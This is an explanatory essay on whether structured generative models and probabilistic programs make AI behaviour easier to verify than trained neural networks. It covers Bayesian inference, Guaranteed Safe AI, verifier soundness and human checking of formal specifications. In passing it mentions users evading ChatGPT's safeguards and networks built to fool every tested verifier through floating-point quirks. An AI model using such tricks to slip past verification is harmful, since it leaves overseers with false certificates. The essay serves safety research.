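# Do systems with built-in structure offer better routes to verifiable behavior?

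## Structured generative models and the case for them

A structured generative model is a computer model in which people write down, before any training, an account of how observations come about. For a household robot, the account might be that a room contains objects, each object has a shape and a position, and light from those objects produces an image when it reaches the camera lens. Given an image, the robot's software infers which objects probably produced it. The main alternative, dominant since the 2010s, is the scaled learned system, a large neural network whose behavior comes mainly from training with large amounts of data and computation. Large language models are the best-known example. Nobody writes an account of objects or grammar into such a network, so any account it contains forms during training.

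Some researchers think structured models are the better foundation for AI whose behavior people must be able to verify, because engineers can inspect such models, constrain them and prove things about them. This position combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) traces the split between probabilistic machine learning and deep learning to each research community's basic tool. Probabilistic machine learning relies on inference, which means computing or approximating the probabilities of unseen causes given the observations. Deep learning relies on optimization, usually adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) makes a similar distinction between a pattern-recognition approach that "treats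 prediction as primary" and an approach that starts from models of the world.

A structural prior is an assumption about how the world or the task is organized, which designers build into a system before it learns from data. One example is the assumption that a scene consists of separate solid objects. A generative model represents how hidden causes, called latent variables, produce observations, so that one can infer the causes from the observations.

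### A mug on a table

A depth sensor, a camera that measures the distance to each visible surface, points at a table. The probability that a mug is on the table is 0.2. If the mug is there, the sensor shows a mug-sized blob with probability 0.9. If it is not, a reflection or other disturbance produces such a blob with probability 0.1. Given that the sensor shows a blob, what is the probability that the mug is there?

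Whether the mug is there is the latent variable. Its probability before anyone looks at the sensor, 0.2, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observation under each possible cause, here 0.9 and 0.1. The posterior is the probability of the cause after the observation, and Bayes' rule supplies it. A mug and a blob occur together with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a blob without a mug with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Blobs therefore occur with probability 0.26 in all, and

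P(mug | blob) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The same model fits into a few lines of code. The notation below slightly simplifies GenJAX, a language that Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*.

```
@gen
def table():
    mug = bernoulli(0.2) @ "mug"
    chance = 0.9 if mug else 0.1
    blob = bernoulli(chance) @ "blob"
    return mug
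```

Each `bernoulli` tosses a weighted coin, and the `@` names the outcome. This is a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so defines a generative model that a user can condition on data. Running it forwards produces imaginary tables, some with mugs and some with blobs. Conditioning it on "blob" being true gives the posterior.

Suppose an engineer instead trains a neural network on a hundred thousand labeled depth images, and it also outputs 0.69 for this one. The network contains no line with 0.2 in it. If a fifth of the training images showed mugs, that frequency affected the weights, but it is mixed there with the sensor's error rate and everything else the training data had in common. When the robot moves to a workshop where mugs are rare, the engineer has to retrain the network or correct its output from outside. In the program, she changes 0.2 to 0.02, and the posterior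 falls to about 0.16. She can also use the program to answer questions nobody planned for, such as how probable the mug is when no blob appears (about 0.03 with the original 0.2). If the robot keeps reaching for mugs that are not there, she can look for the error in three numbers, one dependence between two variables, and the method of inference.

Captchas, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to keep bots out, are a more realistic example of the same contrast. Van de Meent and colleagues point out that the neural route requires collecting and labeling a very large number of Captchas and training a network to map images to text. On the probabilistic route, someone writes a program that generates Captchas in roughly the right style and conditions it on the image to be read. In one of their examples, noise makes it almost impossible to tell whether the string is "aG8BPY" or "aG8RPY",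 and the posterior reflects that uncertainty.

### How a computer finds the posterior

For the mug, inference takes one division. The difficult part is computing the denominator, which sums over every way a blob could have come about. The mug example had only two, which gave 0.26. A six-character Captcha drawn from digits and upper- and lowercase letters has about 57 billion possible strings, even before accounting for fonts and noise. Van de Meent and colleagues call the sum in the denominator, or the integral that replaces it for continuous quantities, "the complicating crux of Bayesian inference". Most systems therefore approximate the posterior by sampling.

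The simplest sampler guesses and checks. It runs the mug program a thousand times and discards every run that did not produce a blob. About 260 runs remain, of which about 180 contain a mug, and 180/260 is the same answer as before. Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* applies the method to an election in which a poll of a hundred voters splits 51 to 49. The program draws the true vote share at random between 0 and 1, simulates a hundred voters, and repeats this millions of times. The candidate ahead in the poll wins the election in 58 percent of the runs that reproduce the poll. The method always approaches the correct answer as the number of runs grows, but it is impractical for detailed observations because practically no random run will reproduce a given depth image pixel for pixel.

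Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps one guess and revises it. In the mug example, the blob is held fixed and the algorithm might start from "no mug". At each step it proposes the opposite state and compares how probable each state is together with the blob, which is 0.18 with the mug and 0.08 without. It always accepts a move to the more probable state, and accepts a move to the less probable one with probability 0.08/0.18, or 4/9. The states form a Markov chain, meaning that each depends only on the one before. In the long run the chain spends 69 percent of its steps at "mug", which matches the posterior probability. The algorithm never computes the sum of 0.26, so it scales to problems where nobody could compute the sum.

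*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) gives a version for programs in general. The algorithm records one complete run, picks one random choice in it, proposes a new value, reruns whatever depended on the old value, and then accepts or rejects the altered run. The paper tests it on a standard puzzle in which the grass is wet and either rain or a sprinkler may be the cause. With 30 revisions per sample, the estimates settled on the pattern that people find natural, in which usually one of the two causes is present and rarely both.

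Sequential Monte Carlo suits data that arrive over time. It maintains a population of guesses, called particles. Suppose about 200 of a thousand particles contain a mug. When the first blob arrives, the algorithm weights each particle by the probability of the blob under that guess, which is 0.9 with a mug and 0.1 without. It then draws a new population in proportion to the weights, and about 690 particles contain a mug. After a second blob about 950 do, which matches the exact answer of 0.95 for two independent readings of a mug that stays put.

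Both methods can fail without obvious signs. With only ten particles, there is an 11 percent chance that none contains a mug at the start, and no number of blobs will then introduce one unless the algorithm has a further step for reviving lost possibilities. A Markov chain can linger in one region of a large space and miss a better explanation elsewhere. Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues write in *Past, Present, and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference* that such methods "can and often do fail", and treat diagnostic checks as essential before anyone interprets a result.

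A structured system can go wrong in its model or in its inference, and an experiment by Becker and colleagues separates the two. The task was to fit a curve to scattered points, some of them outliers. The first program assumed the same small measurement noise for every point. Sampling worked well, but the resulting curve fit the points tightly and missed the trend a person would see. The second program gave each point a hidden flag, true with probability 0.1, that marked it as an outlier. This model was sensible, but the extra latent variables made inference harder, and a guess-and-check method with 100,000 particles still kept several curves that did not suit the data. The second program recovered both the curve and the outliers only with a better sampler, built from Markov chain methods. An engineer who had seen only the first two results might well have blamed the wrong component.

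### Degrees of structure

The mug program and the trained network differ widely in how much people fix in advance, and other systems fall between and beyond them. Hand-written rules, such as "report a mug whenever a blob is between eight and twelve centimeters tall", are at one extreme, where people fix everything and the system learns nothing. A probabilistic program fixes which variables exist and how they depend on one another, but it can leave the numbers to be learned from data. In the wet-grass program of Goodman and colleagues, changing one line replaces the fixed probability of rain with a distribution over possible probabilities, and the program then learns that probability from observations of other days.

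Designers can also build an assumption into the shape of a neural network. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every location of an image, so shifting the input shifts the filter's response by the same amount (apart from effects at the edges). The designer has assumed that a mug looks the same wherever it appears, and the network learns the rest in training. The plain transformer, the architecture behind large language models, assumes less, but it too has priors. It uses the same weights at every position in a text, it moves information between positions by a weighted lookup known as attention, and without added markers of position it would treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words. These priors differ in subject from those in the mug program. From the symmetry of a convolutional network, an engineer can infer a property of every function the network could learn,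 but not which part of the trained network, if any, represents the mug.

Real systems combine hand-written structure with learned parts. In *Picture*, Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues describe a short program that reconstructs a three-dimensional face from a photograph. It draws random shapes and textures for the nose, eyes, outline and lips, adds a random light and camera position, renders the result and compares it with the photograph. But the average face and its typical variations come from data, and the comparison can use the internal features of a trained neural network instead of raw pixels. Staton shows programs that treat an entire language model as one random choice among others. Such a program draws words from the model and conditions on a rule, for instance that no word may exceed five letters. A reader can inspect the rule, but this gives no insight into the language model.

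Staton also reproduces a scale, from a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, that ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A world model is a description of the environment that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Level 0 has no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a black-box simulator produced by training. At level 2, a learned system generates causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the causal models in full, whoever or whatever wrote them, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the safety requirement must hold in every possible world. The scale measures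 how well people can check a model, not whether people wrote it. Staton considers probabilistic programming languages "one good candidate" for writing world models and asks who is to write them.

An AI system could build the structured model itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that are both accurate and open to formal analysis, building a symbolic summary of their surroundings as they gather experience. If that works, designers would have less need to choose between structure and learning.

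### Where the approach comes from

The oldest source of structured generative models is analysis by synthesis, the idea that perception works by guessing what is out there, producing the sensation that the guess would cause, and comparing it with the actual sensation. In vision, this is called inverse graphics, and it means searching for the three-dimensional scene that would produce the observed image. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the approach had been less popular in computer vision than networks trained to label images directly because inference was slow and each new problem required a lot of special engineering in both the model and the inference.

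Structured generative models also have roots in cognitive science, where Bayesian models treat much of human thought as inference in a generative model of the world. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, illustrate this with tug-of-war. Suppose player A beats player B, and B then beats three other people. Observers conclude that A is strong, although they have seen A pull only once. They become less sure if they learn that B wasn't trying in the match against A. A short program captures these judgments. In it, each person has a fixed strength and may be lazy in a given match, and the team with the greater total pull wins. The same definitions cover teams of any size and new players. On this view, human concepts resemble functions in a probabilistic programming language, and people can recombine them without limit.

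Probabilistic programming languages developed over the same period. Statisticians had BUGS, begun in Cambridge in 1989, in which a user states how the variables depend on one another and the software derives the sampler. Its best-known successor is Stan, which Štrumbelj and colleagues regard as emblematic of the period since 2010. Computer scientists wanted to express models that do not fit a fixed diagram of variables, such as models of scenes with an unknown number of objects. Pfeffer (2019) dates the first functional language of this kind, the mainly theoretical Stochastic Lisp, to 1997 and the first practical one, IBAL, to 2001.

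Church, first presented in 2008, made the idea general. A Church program can express any probability distribution that a computer can sample from, and a single operation, `query`, conditions any program on any statement about its results. This generality made inference slow, and its designers described their implementation as "not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning applications". Much of the work since then has tried to make inference faster. Picture, from 2015, speeds up the search for a scene that matches a photograph by first sampling many imaginary scenes from the model and using the closest matches as starting points. It performed about as well as purpose-built systems on faces, human poses and the shapes of objects. Gen followed in 2019 and lets its users assemble the inference method as well as the model. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, a short Gen program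 that combined rendering, deep learning and random simulation inferred body poses in three dimensions faster and more accurately than some of the team's earlier systems. GenJAX, from January 2026, runs thousands of guesses in parallel on graphics processors. In one demonstration, a simulated robot locates itself from laser range measurements in milliseconds on consumer hardware.

Safety did not motivate this work. The paper on Church lists re-use, modularity and clarity of description as the benefits of a formal language for models. The case for structured systems as a route to verifiable behavior relies on the same benefits, but also needs them to make behavior easier to verify.

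### The argument in five premises

ProbComp's *Probabilistic Computation Project* (2026), the manifesto of a research program with close ties to MIT, claims that, unlike neural networks, probabilistic programs can "report what they know, what they don't ..." and can be designed in modules, debugged and tested. The argument that these properties lead to behavior people can rely on needs five premises, and a failure in any one of them weakens the conclusion. Most of the premises are comparative, because the question is whether structure offers a better route than scaled learning. The example is again the mug program, attached to a robot that closes its gripper only when the probability of a mug exceeds 0.9.

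The readability premise is that competent people can inspect a structured system more successfully than a neural network that does the same job. Inspecting a system means looking inside it to find out what its parts stand for and how they produce its output. People can do this with six lines of code, but that is little evidence for the premise. The premise is false if readers of a very large program predict its behavior no better than analysts with good tools predict a network's, or if the names in the program mislead them. For example, a bowl of the right size would cause the same blob as a mug, and the program would attribute the blob to a variable called "mug". *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* rejects the premise outright.

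Structure is also supposed to constrain behavior by making some actions impossible or improbable by construction. With exact inference, for example, the gripper's probability after a single reading can only be 0.69 or 0.03, so the robot can never grasp on the strength of one reading, whatever the sensor picks up. A grasp takes two blobs, which raise the probability to 0.95. A network that maps depth images to probabilities has no such ceiling and may output 0.99 for some odd pattern of pixels. But an engineer could put a filter behind the network that requires two positive readings before any grasp. The premise of constraint therefore depends on cases where built-in structure excludes harmful behavior that a simple filter around a learned system would let through. The premise fails if every such case is trivial or if the excluded behaviors were never the dangerous ones.

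The premise of checkability holds that verification, meaning proof that a stated property holds for every case in a stated range, takes less labor and computation for structured systems than for learned ones. In the mug program, verifying "no grasp after a single reading" takes two divisions. The corresponding proof for a network has to cover every depth image in the range, and a modest depth image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. This comparison favors the program because it assumes that the image has already been reduced to "blob" or "no blob", and in practice a neural network may well do that step. It also assumes exact inference. A sampler with a handful of particles can return 1.0 where the true posterior is 0.69, and a proof about the posterior does not cover that error. The premise would be false if the proofs that matter had to cover samplers and learned components and took as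 much work there as they do for a network.

Even if the proof exists, it is a proof about the program. The premise of fit with the world holds that what engineers prove of the model is also true, within known limits, of the machine at work. Misspecification, a mismatch between a model's assumptions and the process that produces the data, threatens this premise. If the robot faces a polished table where reflections cause false blobs with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, the true posterior after one blob is 0.36, but the program still computes 0.69. The program can also be wrong when the rate of false blobs stays at 0.1, if the reflections are steady, so that a false blob in the first reading guarantees another in the second. A second blob is then slightly more likely without a mug than with one, and the probability should fall from 0.69 to about 0.67, but the program computes 0.95 and the gripper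 closes. Every theorem about the program remains true in both cases. The usual repair is to add the missing cause to the model, as Becker and colleagues did with their outlier flags, but each addition gives people more to read and makes inference harder. The premise fails if models accurate enough to trust are regularly too large to inspect or verify.

The last premise, capability, is that structured systems can do important jobs well enough for someone to choose them over a scaled learned system. ProbComp foresees systems that learn from one or a few examples using tens of watts of power. Vision systems such as 3DP3 and Bayes3D are the main test so far. One objection to the premise is the Bitter Lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge of a domain. No hand-written probabilistic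 program converses or writes software as a large language model does, so the premise would already be false if it required that. But it can be read more modestly. A structured system would satisfy it by handling only a robot's perception, or by serving only as the world model engineers use to check a learned controller's plans, provided it did that narrower job about as well as the network it replaced.

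## What it takes to verify behavior

People use "verify" for several kinds of evidence that differ greatly in strength. Suppose the mug robot takes two readings of each table and closes its gripper only if both show a blob. Its builders want it to close on empty space at no more than 1 percent of tables.

### Four kinds of evidence

The builders can try the robot on some tables and watch what it does. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines testing as checking a specification against finitely many inputs, and contrasts it with proof, which covers all possible inputs. Testing can show that a system violates its specification, but not that it will meet the specification on inputs nobody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, and that users still found ways around its safeguards within a day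 of release.

A statistical guarantee requires test cases drawn at random from the conditions the system will meet. If the robot closes on nothing at 8 of 1,000 such tables, the builders can be 95 percent confident that the true rate lies between about 0.35 and 1.6 percent, so they still can't tell whether the robot meets the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still pass the test 37 percent of the time. They add that the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

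The builders can prove a result relative to a model without testing the robot on any tables. In the mug program, 80 percent of tables have no mug, and each reading of an empty table has a 0.1 probability of producing a false blob. If the readings err independently, the robot closes on nothing at 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 percent of tables. This figure is exact for the program, and it is correct for the real tables if the program describes them correctly.

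A proof about code need not include a model of the tables. The builders might prove that the control software never sends the "close" command unless both readings registered a blob. That proof would hold in any kitchen, but it wouldn't establish how often a blob is a mug. The builders also have to prove it about the code that actually runs, because computers round numbers and the order of operations can change the result. In double precision with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to build neural networks that behave well as mathematical functions but misbehave on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested failed to detect the problem.

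### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a system and a property and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Testing that answers "true" whenever it finds no failures is also complete but not sound, because it never rejects a system that has the property but will pass some that don't.

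Many practical verifiers are sound and incomplete because they replace exact values with ranges. Suppose a network computes r + (1 − r) from a reading r between 0 and 1. The result is always 1. A verifier that tracks ranges calculates that r and 1 − r each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. If it is used to check whether the output stays below 1.5, it returns "unknown". Exact methods avoid this problem, but the time they need can grow explosively with the size of the network. Another limit remains regardless of computing power. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives an incompleteness result for any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can enumerate. The result applies to the verification of both networks and hand-written programs.

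Unsoundness is worse for safety than incompleteness, because an unsound verifier can issue false certificates, while an incomplete one leaves some good systems uncertified. Verifiers are software and have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore included a set of problems with planted counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. Every property in the set is false, so a verifier that reports a proof of one probably has a bug.

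### What gets checked

A proof can be about the procedure that learns or infers, the model that the procedure produces, or a single output. The long-run guarantee for Markov chain Monte Carlo is about a procedure. It covers every program one might run the procedure on, but it doesn't establish whether a particular run was long enough. The 0.8 percent figure is about a model, and a check of one planned arm movement against a map of the table is about an output.

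A system's output and the process that produced it can differ in how easy they are to inspect. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a neural network that reads a set of labeled examples and returns an explicit logical rule. People can read the rule and test it on new cases, even though they cannot follow how the network arrived at it.

Inspecting, constraining and verifying a system are also separate tasks. Consider a decision tree with a million nodes that uses a few dozen measurements to decide whether to grasp an object. If the tree is balanced, an engineer can trace any one decision through about twenty yes-or-no questions, but she can't read half a million endpoints and work out what the tree will do in general. A computer can check all the endpoints in moments and report whether any of them allows grasping an object hotter than 60 degrees. The tree's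 readable form does not prevent it from having such an endpoint.

A small neural network can be verifiable even if nobody can say what any of its units represents. A network with 20 units, each of which either outputs zero or passes on its weighted input, has at most 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of active and inactive units. Within each pattern, the network is a linear function, so a solver can check a property one pattern at a time and prove it for every input in a range. However, each additional unit can double the number of patterns.

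In other cases engineers can check only a system's output, without examining the system itself. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having a language model translate a program from C to Rust and prove that the two versions do the same thing. The proof serves as a certificate that a small trusted program can check, and they estimate that this checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. The language model can be wrong nine times out of ten without harming anyone who runs only the translations that pass. But the certificate covers only one property of one translation, and the user needs a safe alternative when no proof passes.

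Constraining behavior requires even less. A current limiter on the gripper's motor caps its force whatever the controller does, so nobody has to read the controller or prove anything about it. But limiting individual actions may not make the overall result safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies of verification for agents built on language models, highlights an experiment with agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task.

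### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine model-based proof with output checking in a family of approaches they call Guaranteed Safe AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a research direction. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee made from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Formally, a policy π chooses actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m gives, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), which must fall within a permissible range.

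For the mug robot, π is "close after two blobs", m is the mug program, and ψ can be the probability of closing on nothing. The verifier computes 0.008, so the robot meets its limit of 0.01. Because m may allow a set of distributions, the builders can also give a range for the sensor's error rate if they don't know it exactly. If the probability of a false blob is anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the worst case is 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.018, which is over the limit. Requiring three blobs in three readings lowers the worst case to 0.0027, but the robot then picks up only 73 percent of the mugs in front of it, down from 81 percent.

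The scale from level 0 to level 5 that Staton reproduces covers only the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications and verifiers on scales that follow the same principle but have more levels.

| Level | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
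| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few tractable properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using internal states as well |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
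| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, combined with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | | The same, with a bound on what a finite run has left uncovered |
| 9 | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The paper treats probabilistic programs mainly as a language for world models. Engineers can write them by hand for environments they know well, and the paper's example for autonomous driving is Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes. For more complex environments, the authors suggest having language models write the programs. They expect this to produce world models of level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result.

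A verifier can also use sampling methods from probabilistic programming, but they rank lower in that role. They guarantee only that the answer becomes correct in the long run, which is level 6, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. The mug calculation reaches level 9 only because the model is small enough for exact arithmetic. A probabilistic program can therefore be a good world model and still lack an adequate verifier.

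The framework places no requirements on the AI that acts. The guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", so a scaled learned system could supply the plans. The case for structure therefore applies to the model of the agent's surroundings rather than to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this model may be easier to make readable than the agent, just as the rules of chess fit on a page while a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. They concede that whether this holds in other domains is an empirical question. Chess is a favorable example because its rules describe the game completely, whereas there is no such set of rules for checking a model of a kitchen.

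### Can people check a specification?

A verifier can establish that a system meets its specification, but checking that the specification expresses what people want is a separate task, which engineers call validation. Lahiri writes that the user is the only authority on whether it does. In one of his examples, GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But it did not require the common elements to appear, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

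In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can validate formal specifications. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold over time. The 62 participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification for a robot's movements. In a simplified notation, G[0,30](distance > 1) means that the robot stays more than one square from its opponents throughout the first 30 steps, and F[0,30](flag) means that it reaches the flag at some point in those steps. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60.

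Participants were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored 50 percent on average. Participants' errors also tended to be the dangerous kind. When a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right, perhaps because they found one winning plan and stopped looking. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

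*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether drawing example paths would help people judge if a specification was valid. Some of the 55 participants had to draw paths before they answered. They drew three winning paths that obeyed the specification to call it valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. Accuracy was 62 percent without drawing, 66 percent with drawing, and 67 percent when software also checked that the paths obeyed the specification. The differences were not significant. Guessing would yield 50 percent because this time there were only two possible answers, so the average of 65 percent is not directly comparable to the earlier 45 percent. Among people who drew without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to illustrate.

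These are small studies of an unfamiliar game, mostly with novices and in a single session, and nobody outside the laboratory appears to have repeated them. A computer could also have answered every question, because winning the game is easy to define formally. The researchers used winning as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". Even so, the results count against any scheme that relies on people reading formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on human readers.

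People may do better with examples. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that shows programmers a specific input and output on which candidate programs differ, so they can judge whether the output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to temporal logic. Users label sample executions as acceptable or not, and the software discards every formula that is inconsistent with the labels. This approach tests the specification and, like other testing, may miss an important case because nobody thought to include it.

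### Inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that outputs a set of logical rules. The user supplies background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples, and the learner looks for rules H such that B and H together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. For example, it might learn "anything hot is off limits" from a few objects that a robot may not touch and a few that it may.

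*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) compares the method with deep learning. The method's clearest advantage is in the model it produces. Suppose the background knowledge includes the rule that a kettle is hot when it is switched on, and the builders want to verify that every switched-on kettle is off limits. The verifier assumes that some switched-on kettle is not off limits. That kettle is hot by the background rule and therefore off limits by the learned rule, which contradicts the assumption and proves the property. The builders can also add a rule as a new clause without retraining, provided it is consistent with the rest. Verification is computationally hard in the worst case for both logic programs and networks, but Leech and colleagues judge that it is often easy in practice for the rules such learners produce.

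The learning procedure is harder to verify. Each step is symbolic, so a person could follow it in principle, but not over thousands of steps. Learners that tolerate noisy data may return rules that don't fit every example, and some probabilistic versions can return rules that contradict the background knowledge. Renaming the symbols doesn't change the result, but reversing the label of a single example can change it completely. Leech and colleagues report a study with 16 participants in which access to the learned program helped people apply a concept they had failed to work out themselves, though it helped less when the program was complex.

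All of this depends on data that already come as symbols, so something has to turn pixels into "kettle" and "hot". Leech and colleagues found that hybrids of the logical method and neural networks tend to lose the properties that made the method attractive. The logical method also lagged far behind deep learning on almost every task, although they note that it had only about 130 listed researchers, against some 420 at a single deep learning laboratory. They suggested using it for specifications. People would give examples of safe and unsafe behavior, the learner would turn them into rules, and people would check the rules before another system had to obey them. The experiments at Lincoln Laboratory cast doubt on the human checking step.

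*ALBI* (2026), by Benterki, Vain and colleagues, uses a language model to propose rules. A logic engine tests them against the examples and returns the failures to the model as feedback. With each of three language models, the system solved all 30 standard tasks, as did Popper, a conventional learner that searches systematically. The system needed 1.4 to 1.7 rounds on average, compared with Popper's 6.8, but took at least four times as long. It also gives up completeness, since a language model may never propose a correct rule even when one exists. One task, about how pointers in a program refer to memory, had no negative examples. One of the models found the correct rules for it but, when asked to simplify them, shortened one into a rule that was wrong. The logic engine accepted the shorter rule because it still implied every positive example.

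## Does explicit structure make a model readable?

A rule such as "anything hot is off limits" is easy to read partly because it uses ordinary words. In a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that other structured models are also easy to read largely because they use ordinary words, and that these words are weak evidence that anyone understands the model.

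### The dispute over labels

Wentworth begins with a causal diagram in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Almost anyone can follow the diagram, but the calculations never use the variables' names. The same mathematics and code could describe a system in which the season affects room temperature and exercise, both of these affect a person's sleep, and sleep affects productivity the next day. Replacing the names with random strings would make the model look far less readable without changing its answers.

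Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the symbols and quantities inside a system to things outside it. Researchers have interpreted a neuron, for example, when they find that it responds robustly to trees. Interpreting a node in a causal diagram means ignoring its name and working out what in the world it tracks. Wentworth considers the two tasks basically identical, because writing "tree" next to a node does not show that the node represents trees. He adds that a name like "sprinkler" can lead people to think they know what a node means, while their ignorance is at least obvious when a network has no labels.

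It is true that the calculations ignore the names, and this is why a bowl can set off a variable called "mug". The claim that both tasks are equally hard is less convincing. Here is the mug program without its names:

```
x1 = bernoulli(0.2)
c = 0.9 if x1 else 0.1
x2 = bernoulli(c)
```

A reader can still see that x1 is a fairly rare condition, that x2 depends only on x1, and that x2 gives the wrong value for x1 one time in ten. If she knows that x2 comes from the depth sensor, she can put various objects on the table and find out what x1 tracks. With a trained network, she would first have to find out which combination of units, if any, corresponds to x1. She has to compare a variable with the world in both cases, but with the explicit model she has much less to search through first.

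In the comments on the post, Wentworth extended the argument to ordinary software. He said that variables in large programs often stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are examples of this. But he granted that, for systems of the same size, the problem is much worse when the system is learned. One critic replied that this gives up the claim in the title. Wentworth answered that a fair comparison needs two systems that solve the same problem, and that people can't write by hand a probabilistic model that does what deep learning does. Such a model would also have to be learned, so its nodes would start out unnamed.

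Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what the comparison holds constant. A small hand-written diagram is easier to read than a large trained network, and nobody in the discussion seriously denied this. It is much less clear whether a large learned diagram would be easier to read than an equally capable network.

### Structure that survives renaming

In one reply, xuan, an MIT doctoral student who worked on probabilistic programming, distinguished structural interpretability from naming interpretability. A model has structural interpretability if its form shows how it works, whatever its parts are called. It has naming interpretability if the names tell a reader what the parts stand for, so replacing the names with random strings removes only naming interpretability.

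One of xuan's examples is a system from 2019 that learns small programs describing how a quantity changes over time. The programs combine a few building blocks, including a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a changepoint, where one pattern gives way to another. Suppose the system analyzes a shop's monthly sales and returns a rising linear trend plus a twelve-month cycle. A reader can see the growth and the yearly cycle without knowing that the numbers are sales. If ninety of a hundred programs drawn from the posterior contain a cycle, the reader can also conclude that the series is probably periodic. The building blocks have these meanings because people chose them before the system learned anything. The same is true of scene graphs in vision, which describe a scene as objects and the relations between them.

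Such blocks can still mislead, because a model's form shows what it computes but doesn't guarantee that anything in the world corresponds to it. For example, if the data cover only a small part of a very long cycle, a trend and a cycle fit about equally well, so a program that contains the word "cycle" may describe something that never repeats.

Learned programs also tend to contain new variables and functions with uninformative names. To address this, xuan pointed to research that uses natural language to guide the search for programs, and to language models that restore meaningful names to obfuscated code. Names produced in these ways can also be wrong, so someone would have to test them.

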